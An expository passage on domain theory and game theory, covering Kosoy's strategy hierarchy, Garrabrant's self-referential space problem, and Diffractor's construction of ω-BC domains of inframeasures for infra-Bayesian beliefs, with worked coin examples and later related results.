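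The hierarchy instead handles loops by having two level-(k+1) strategies respond repeatedly to each other's latest level-k strategies, with new coin flips each time. Kosoy requires each strategy to have a response that it gives with positive probability whatever its input. This gives the process a unique stationary distribution, which is a probability distribution over pairs of level-k strategies that another round of responses leaves unchanged. The players draw a pair from this distribution and repeat the procedure one level down until they reach actions.

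The requirement excludes exact copiers but allows near-copiers. One near-copier in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the level-1 strategy that always cooperates if it reads "cooperate" and cooperates with probability 2^(−m) if it reads "defect". If two such players ever both cooperate, they keep cooperating in every later round. After any other pair of actions, both cooperate in the next round with positive probability. The stationary distribution therefore puts all its weight on mutual cooperation, whereas two exact copiers loop in Diffractor's domain.

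Kosoy conjectured that, for large m, the only stable equilibrium at level 1 consists of strategies like this one. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both players to always defect, but Kosoy's stability condition excludes it because some strategies do equally well against constant defection and better against other opponents. The conjecture depends on the payoffs, because these near-copiers are not in equilibrium if the players would do better on average by taking turns exploiting each other. Kosoy also left open whether the equilibria stop changing at high levels.

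### How much of Garrabrant's problem this solves

Garrabrant asked for a space X that maps continuously onto the continuous functions from X to [0,1]. If we treat [0,1] as a domain with its usual order, the theorem gives a solution to X ≅ [X→[0,1]]. The first three stages are a point, the interval [0,1] and the Scott-continuous functions from [0,1] to itself. All three are continuous lattices, which are domains in which every set has a least upper bound. Abramsky and Jung show that function spaces and bilimits preserve this property.

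This X is homeomorphic to its space of policies, which Eisenstat showed to be impossible for the ordinary interval. His argument relied on the lack of a continuous rule for choosing fixed points, but in domain theory, taking the least fixed point is such a rule. For his upward shifts, the least fixed point jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the shift is positive, which is continuous in the Scott topology.

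The drawback is that policies must be monotone. If agent A takes the first action at least as often as agent B against every opponent, every policy must take the first action at least as often against A as against B. In Matching Pennies, the matching player's best response jumps from tails to heads when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2, but it is Scott-continuous if the player chooses tails at exactly 1/2. The mismatching player needs a decreasing policy, which the domain does not contain. Swapping the names of one player's actions doesn't help, because it makes the matching player's policy decreasing instead. In Chicken, where each player wants to go straight if the other swerves, the swap works because it makes both best responses increasing.

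Domains do not help if [0,1] has its usual topology, because every continuous map from a domain to [0,1] is then constant (which is why the interval is not a retract of a domain). The only continuous policies are therefore constants, and the space of policies is a copy of [0,1]. Every continuous map from X to that space is also constant, so X cannot map continuously onto it.

As a compromise, policies can return intervals of probabilities, ordered by information. Abramsky and Jung's results also cover this case, so there is a domain X isomorphic to the Scott-continuous functions from X to these intervals. A policy can now reverse an opponent's probabilities, because p → 1 − p preserves the information order on intervals. But an agent that returns an exact probability when it reads ⊥ must return the same one to every opponent, so an agent that responds to its opponent must sometimes return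 an interval wider than a single probability.

Diffractor did not reach these solutions, because he was working with bifinite domains and could not see how to fit probabilities into them. He attributed the difficulty to there being infinitely many probabilities, while bifinite domains are limits of finite ones. But a bifinite domain can be infinite, and the infinite lists of answers form one with uncountably many elements. Probabilities don't fit because every element of a bifinite domain must be the least upper bound of compact elements, the ones that approximate themselves. The only compact element of [0,1] is 0, and the only one in the domain of intervals is its bottom element, [0,1].

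Continuous lattices and similar classes of domains avoid this problem when a probability is only the output of a policy. But Kosoy's players also randomize over strategies that are functions of other strategies, so a domain version of the hierarchy would need probability distributions over X inside the equation that defines X. Nisan later sketched such a construction in *My take on higher-order game theory*, with agents that reason at every level at once, but did not settle which domain of distributions to use. In 2019 Diffractor listed combining probabilities with domains among the things he still had to learn.

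## Domains of inframeasures, 2021 and after

Diffractor found a way to put uncertainty inside such equations while working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making. A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees require its prior to give some weight to the truth. The real world, which contains the learner and others like it, is usually too complicated for that. The grain-of-truth problem in games is one example. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, "every even bit copies the bit before it" doesn't specify the odd bits. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff over that set. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy set out the approach in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) after five months of joint work.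 They now call its notation obsolete and recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to beginners.

In March 2021 Diffractor published *Inframeasures and Domain Theory*, which shows that these worst-case beliefs fit into domain theory better than ordinary probabilities do.

### Worst-case expectations

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, p, is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads has an expected payoff of p, which is 0.3 in the worst case. A bet that pays 1 on tails has an expected payoff of 1 − p, which is 0.4 in the worst case. The inframeasure for this coin is the function ψ that assigns to every payoff function its worst-case expected value. If f pays h on heads and t on tails, then ψ(f) is 0.3h + 0.7t when h ≥ t, and 0.6h + 0.4t when h < t.

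This is a crisp infradistribution, an inframeasure given by a closed convex set of probability distributions. A general inframeasure uses a set Ψ of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure whose total need not be 1 and b ≥ 0 is a guaranteed payoff:

ψ(f) = inf { ∫f dm + b : (m, b) in Ψ }

The constants are used for updating. Suppose the agent sees the coin land heads and chooses an action with payoff h, between 0 and 1. If the payoff on tails would have been 0, its expected payoff before the toss was ph, which is lowest at p = 0.3. If the payoff on tails would have been 1, its expected payoff was ph + (1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. The worst-case p therefore depends on the payoff in a branch that did not happen. Storing that branch's contribution in b lets the agent keep its later choices consistent with its original plan.

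On a compact space, an inframeasure is any function ψ from continuous payoff functions to numbers with four properties:

- It is monotone, so a payoff function that is at least as high everywhere has at least as high a value.
- It is concave: ψ(qf + (1 − q)g) ≥ qψ(f) + (1 − q)ψ(g) for every q in [0,1].
- It is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant λ, changing a payoff function by at most ε everywhere changes its value by at most λε.
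- It gives the constant payoff 0 a value of at least 0.

The coin example shows why ψ is concave rather than linear. A half-and-half mix of the two bets pays 0.5 for certain, so its value is 0.5, while the average of the two bets' values is 0.35.

Narrowing the interval to [0.4, 0.5] raises the value of the bet on heads to 0.4 and the value of the bet on tails to 0.5. In general, ψ′ carries at least as much information as ψ if ψ′(f) ≥ ψ(f) for every f. For crisp infradistributions, this means that a smaller set is higher in the order. The bottom element is the set of all distributions, which values each payoff function at its minimum, and least upper bounds are intersections. The crisp infradistributions on a coin are exactly the intervals of probabilities from the domain of intervals. (Infra-Bayesian posts usually order inframeasures the other way round.)

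### Why ordinary probability is harder

The probabilistic powerdomain is domain theory's standard domain of probability distributions over a domain D. In it, μ ≤ ν if ν gives every Scott-open set at least as much probability as μ does. But this construction does not always preserve least upper bounds that exist in D.

The four-element diamond shows this. Let its elements stand for no answers, an answer to question 1 only, an answer to question 2 only, and answers to both. Let μ assign probability 1/2 to an answer to question 1 only and 1/2 to no answers, and let ν do the same for question 2. Under any distribution above both μ and ν, each question is answered with probability at least 1/2. One such distribution assigns probability 1/2 to each single answer, and another assigns 1/2 to both answers and 1/2 to none. A least upper bound would have to lie below both of these, so the probability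 that both questions are answered would be 0, and the probability that at least one is answered would be at most 1/2. But if each question is answered with probability at least 1/2 and both are never answered together, at least one is answered with probability 1, so no least upper bound exists.

This is a serious problem because self-referential equations need a class of domains that is cartesian closed, and so closed under function spaces. By a classification theorem, every such class lies inside either the FS-domains or the L-domains. In an L-domain, the elements below any given element form a complete lattice. Every distribution on the diamond lies below the one that always answers both questions, so the diamond's probabilistic powerdomain would have to be a complete lattice to be an L-domain, and it is not. It was unknown whether a suitable class exists inside the FS-domains. The Jung–Tix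 problem, named after Achim Jung and Regina Tix's 1998 paper, asks whether any cartesian closed class of domains is also closed under the probabilistic powerdomain. It was open when Diffractor wrote in 2021, and it is unclear whether anyone has settled it since.

Domain theory can still be used for probabilistic programs. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) says the common belief that it can't be may come from a superficial reading of Jung and Tix, and cites several purely domain-theoretic treatments. One approach separates the types that can hold distributions from the types that can hold functions. Another uses a more general class of spaces, which Diffractor thought took one "rather far afield".

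Using sets of distributions solves the diamond's problem, because the set of all distributions above both μ and ν is a crisp infradistribution and is their least upper bound.

### Extending expectations

The inframeasures of 2020 assigned values only to bounded payoff functions that were continuous under the usual topology on the numbers. Domain theory uses Scott-continuous payoff functions. On an ordinary metric space these are the lower-semicontinuous functions, which may jump as long as they take the lower value at the jump. An example is a bet that pays 1 if a number in [0,1] is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

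For a single probability distribution, one could extend expectations to such functions with the dominated convergence theorem. If a bounded sequence of functions f₁, f₂, ... converges to f at every point, their expected values converge to that of f. This can fail for worst-case expectations. Let ψ be complete ignorance about a number in [0,1], so that ψ(f) is the minimum of f. Let fₙ equal 1 except for a V-shaped dip, which begins at 0, reaches the value 0 at 2^(−n) and ends at 2^(−n+1). Every fₙ has minimum 0, but the dip eventually moves past any given point, so the functions converge to the constant 1, whose minimum is 1. Under any fixed distribution the expected value of fₙ would converge to 1, but the worst-case distribution can change with n and put all its probability at the bottom of the dip.

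The dips move, so this sequence does not increase. For increasing sequences, Diffractor (2021) proves in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* that the values converge. For each n, he picks a pair (mₙ, bₙ) in Ψ that comes close to the worst case for fₙ. If the constants bₙ grow without limit, so do the values, and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, a compactness property of Ψ gives a subsequence of pairs that converges to some (m, b) in Ψ. For any fixed j, every later function is at least fⱼ, so the limit of the values ψ(fₙ) is at least ∫fⱼ dm + b. This holds for every j, so by the ordinary monotone convergence theorem for m, the limit is at least ∫f dm + b, which is at least ψ(f). The limit also cannot exceed ψ(f), because every fₙ is at most f.

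Compactness is essential here. On the natural numbers, let fₙ equal 1 on the first n numbers and 0 on the rest. Under complete ignorance, each fₙ has value 0, but their limit, the constant function 1, has value 1. The 2020 definition already excluded complete ignorance on such a space.

The theorem determines ψ's value on every lower-semicontinuous function that is bounded below. Such a function is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions, and ψ's value on it is the limit of ψ's values on the sequence, whichever sequence one chooses. Diffractor constructs the sequence with a selection theorem, but a classical formula also works: fₙ(x) is the smaller of n and the infimum over y of f(y) + n·d(x, y), where d is the distance. The theorem also shows that ψ preserves least upper bounds of increasing sequences of payoff functions. Since ψ is monotone, it is therefore Scott-continuous.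 This means that inframeasures belong to the function spaces of domain theory, although their definition doesn't mention those spaces.

### Which domains and which spaces

In 2019 Diffractor had recommended the class of bifinite domains, which excludes the unit interval. He now chose the ω-BC domains instead. "BC" stands for bounded-complete, which means that any set of elements with an upper bound has a least upper bound. "ω" means that some countable set of elements can approximate all the others. For intervals of probabilities, the ones with rational endpoints are enough. A computer needs something like this, since it can represent only countably many things. Complete lattices have more structure, but joining two of them above a new bottom doesn't produce a complete lattice, because elements from different sides have no common upper bound.

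The underlying space X, whose points the beliefs are about, must meet three conditions. One is that X must be second-countable, meaning that countably many open sets generate all the others. The other payoff functions can then be built from those that take a rational value on one of these sets and the bottom value elsewhere. Another is that X must be compact, which among other things ensures that a Scott-continuous payoff function is bounded below. Every domain with a bottom element ⊥ is compact, since any open set that contains ⊥ is the whole domain.

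Diffractor introduced the remaining condition himself and calls it "locally hull-compact". The space needs a base of open sets, closed under finite intersections, and a rule K that encloses each base set U in a compact set K(U). Larger base sets must get larger enclosures. For any point x in an open set O, some base set U must contain x and have K(U) inside O. Diffractor needed the condition for a single step about concavity and suspected that a better proof might avoid it. Compact Polish spaces satisfy all three conditions, with K(U) as the closure of U, and so do all ω-BC domains. One can therefore form beliefs about a domain, then beliefs about those beliefs, and so on.

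### The domain of inframeasures

When X meets the conditions, the space of all Scott-continuous functions from payoff functions to numbers is an ω-BC domain with a top element. Most of these functions are not inframeasures, because they are not concave. By Diffractor's retraction theorem, a nonempty subset P of such a domain D is itself an ω-BC domain if P contains the least upper bounds of its directed subsets and the greatest lower bounds of all its nonempty subsets.

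In the proof, we add the top of D to P if P lacks it, and send each element of D to the least element of P above it. This map fixes every element of P. It is also Scott-continuous because, for any directed set A in D, the images of A's members have a least upper bound in P, and this bound is the least element of P above the least upper bound of A. P therefore inherits the structure of D, and keeps it after we remove the added top.

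Sending each element to the *greatest* element of P below it would not work, because pointwise maxima of inframeasures need not be concave. For example, if one coin's probability of heads is in [0.1, 0.2] and another's is in [0.8, 0.9], the larger of the two values is 0.8 for both a bet on heads and a bet on tails. Concavity would then require half of each bet to be worth at least 0.8, but that combination always pays 0.5. The smaller of the two values is 0.1 for each bet, and taking the minimum for every payoff function gives the inframeasure for the interval [0.1, 0.9].

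The greatest lower bound of infinitely many inframeasures is harder to handle, because their pointwise infimum may not be Scott-continuous. Diffractor shows that their greatest lower bound in D is an inframeasure, and so concludes that the inframeasures over X form an ω-BC domain. Crisp infradistributions and several other classes also form ω-BC domains, because greatest lower bounds and directed least upper bounds preserve the defining properties of these classes.

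Write □D for the domain of inframeasures over an ω-BC domain D. A continuous map g from D to E turns a belief ψ about D into a belief about E, which gives each payoff function f on E the value ψ(f∘g). This makes □ a functor. Diffractor also shows that it is locally continuous, meaning that the map on beliefs depends Scott-continuously on g. By Abramsky and Jung's results, □ can then appear in self-referential equations alongside function spaces and sums. For the two-player game, one can now write

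A ≅ [B→□A] ⊕ V

B ≅ [A→□B] ⊕ V

where a strategy may respond to its opponent with an uncertain belief about which strategy to use next. This is the ingredient that a domain version of Kosoy's hierarchy lacked, although □A contains worst-case beliefs as well as single distributions.

Daniel Filan conjectured that □ is also a monad, a construction that programmers use to chain uncertain steps, and Diffractor confirmed it. One operation turns a point x into certainty about x, which assigns f the value f(x). The other combines a belief about D with a map from D to beliefs about E. Suppose the result of tossing the coin with p in [0.3, 0.6] determines which coin is tossed second. The second coin's chance of heads is at least 0.5 if the first lands heads, and at least 0.1 if it lands tails. A bet on heads in the second toss is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

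### What the construction leaves out

The original definition allowed any Lipschitz constant, but the new one requires the constant to be 1. Without a fixed limit, greatest lower bounds can fail to exist. For example, fix a point x and let ψₙ(f) = n·f(x) for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The infimum of these is f(x) when f(x) ≥ 0 and −∞ when f(x) is negative. Crisp infradistributions all have constant 1, so they still qualify. Some other infradistributions do not, such as the smaller of 2f(x) and 1/2 + f(x)/2, even though it gives the constant payoffs 0 and 1 their usual values. Diffractor suggested that scaling the Lipschitz constant to 1 might be a better way to normalize inframeasures anyway.

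The restriction to compact spaces is a more serious limitation, since many of the Polish spaces used in infra-Bayesianism are not compact. Inframeasures still exist on those spaces, but the theorem does not show that they form an ω-BC domain.

Diffractor also left the class of *sharp* infradistributions unresolved. A sharp infradistribution represents complete ignorance within a compact set K, so it values f at its minimum on K. A greatest lower bound of such beliefs needs a smallest compact set containing all the sets involved, and some non-Hausdorff spaces have none. This problem is resolved if X is itself an ω-BC domain. The minimum then depends only on the upward closure of K, and intersections of compact upward-closed sets are compact, so there is a smallest compact upward-closed set containing all the sets involved. The sharp infradistributions then form the Smyth powerdomain, a standard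 construction that is also an ω-BC domain.

### Toward an implementation

Diffractor did not know Haskell and used domain theory as a stand-in for a program. A commenter sketched how one might begin writing such a program. The sketch represents a real number by a function that takes a threshold, returns normally if the number is above the threshold, and fails otherwise. If failure counts as ⊥, a program can confirm that a value is above 0.3 but can never confirm that it is not, which matches the Scott topology. An inframeasure would be a function from payoff functions to numbers represented this way.

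The commenter did not see how Haskell's types could enforce concavity or the Lipschitz condition. Programs that catch errors would also break the abstraction. The comments also mention Coq and Agda, whose types can express such properties, and a dissertation by Jared Tobin that represents ordinary distributions in Haskell in a similar way. None of the comments includes a working library.

### Later results

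In the 2021 post, Diffractor treats inframeasures over domains only as functions on payoffs. He could not yet prove that each one is also the worst case over a set of pairs (m, b), as on ordinary spaces. He proved this in *Infra-Miscellanea*, which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page dates to 22 April 2022. The proof adapts a theorem by Walter Roth to show that there is an affine Scott-continuous function between any concave Scott-continuous function and a convex function above it. It follows that every inframeasure over an ω-BC domain is the greatest lower bound of the affine functions above it, each of which is a pair (m, b).

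The proof of the earlier theorem for ordinary spaces used the wrong topology, and a companion post repaired the theorem. One counterexample to the original version is the function on the natural numbers that assigns to each f the limit inferior of f(0), f(1), f(2), and so on. This function has all four properties of an inframeasure, but it is not the worst case over any set of pairs. The counterexample requires a space that is not compact, so it does not affect the domains of 2021.

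*Infra-Miscellanea* also applies the least-fixed-point theorem to beliefs. Given a map k from each point of a compact space to a belief about the next point, the procedure starts from complete ignorance, applies k repeatedly and takes the least upper bound. Diffractor says that if k is a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, this procedure finds it, but that fails for chains that cycle. A chain that always swaps heads and tails has one stationary distribution, 1/2 each, but it changes the probability of heads from p to 1 − p. This maps the interval [0, 1] to itself, so the procedure never gets past complete ignorance.

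The procedure works for the near-copiers in Kosoy's hierarchy, ending in certainty of mutual cooperation, but for two exact copiers it stays at complete ignorance.

### Academic parallels and uptake

Computer scientists had already combined probability with worst-case choice. In 2007 Jean Goubault-Larrecq introduced *previsions*, functions that assign values to Scott-continuous payoff functions. A prevision is superlinear if scaling a payoff function scales its value by the same factor, and if the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. Normalized superlinear previsions are essentially crisp infradistributions. *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024) shows that, for all topological spaces, their monad arises by combining the Smyth construction with the construction for distributions. Diffractor's version adds the constants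 b that infra-Bayesian updating needs. It still fits a similar pattern when payoffs lie in [0,1] and the total mass of m plus b is at most 1. *Infra-Miscellanea* encodes each such pair (m, b) as a distribution over X and two extra outcomes, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0.

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) starts from imprecise probability, where a convex set of distributions is called a credal set. It constructs a Scott-continuous map from credal sets to intervals of probabilities. Given disjoint open sets O₁ and O₂, where O₂ contains the points known to lie outside the event, the interval runs from the lowest probability of O₁ to one minus the lowest probability of O₂. For the coin, with heads as O₁ and tails as O₂, this recovers [0.3, 0.6]. In inframeasure terms, the endpoints are the value of a bet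 on O₁ and one minus the value of a bet on O₂. With three or more outcomes, the intervals can carry less information than the inframeasure, because different credal sets can give the same interval for every event but different values for some other payoff function.

Edalat and colleagues also derive an interval version of Bayes' rule. In their example, a disease affects between 1% and 5% of people, and a test detects 85–95% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1–10%. After a positive test, the probability of disease is between 7.9% and 83.3%, whereas using the midpoints of the input ranges gives 33.6%. For credal sets, they update each distribution separately and take the lowest and highest results. An infra-Bayesian update also accounts for how probable each distribution made the evidence and what the agent would have received had the evidence not occurred.

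Infra-Bayesian researchers seem to have made little use of the 2021 construction. LessWrong's list of infra-Bayesian posts runs to December 2025, and no other title on the list mentions domain theory. Diffractor's 2022 posts develop the theory further, but nobody appears to have used □ to build the space of agents that motivated the 2019 post. Nisan's sketch of agents that reason at every level at once still lacked a domain of distributions, so it would be a natural place to try □.
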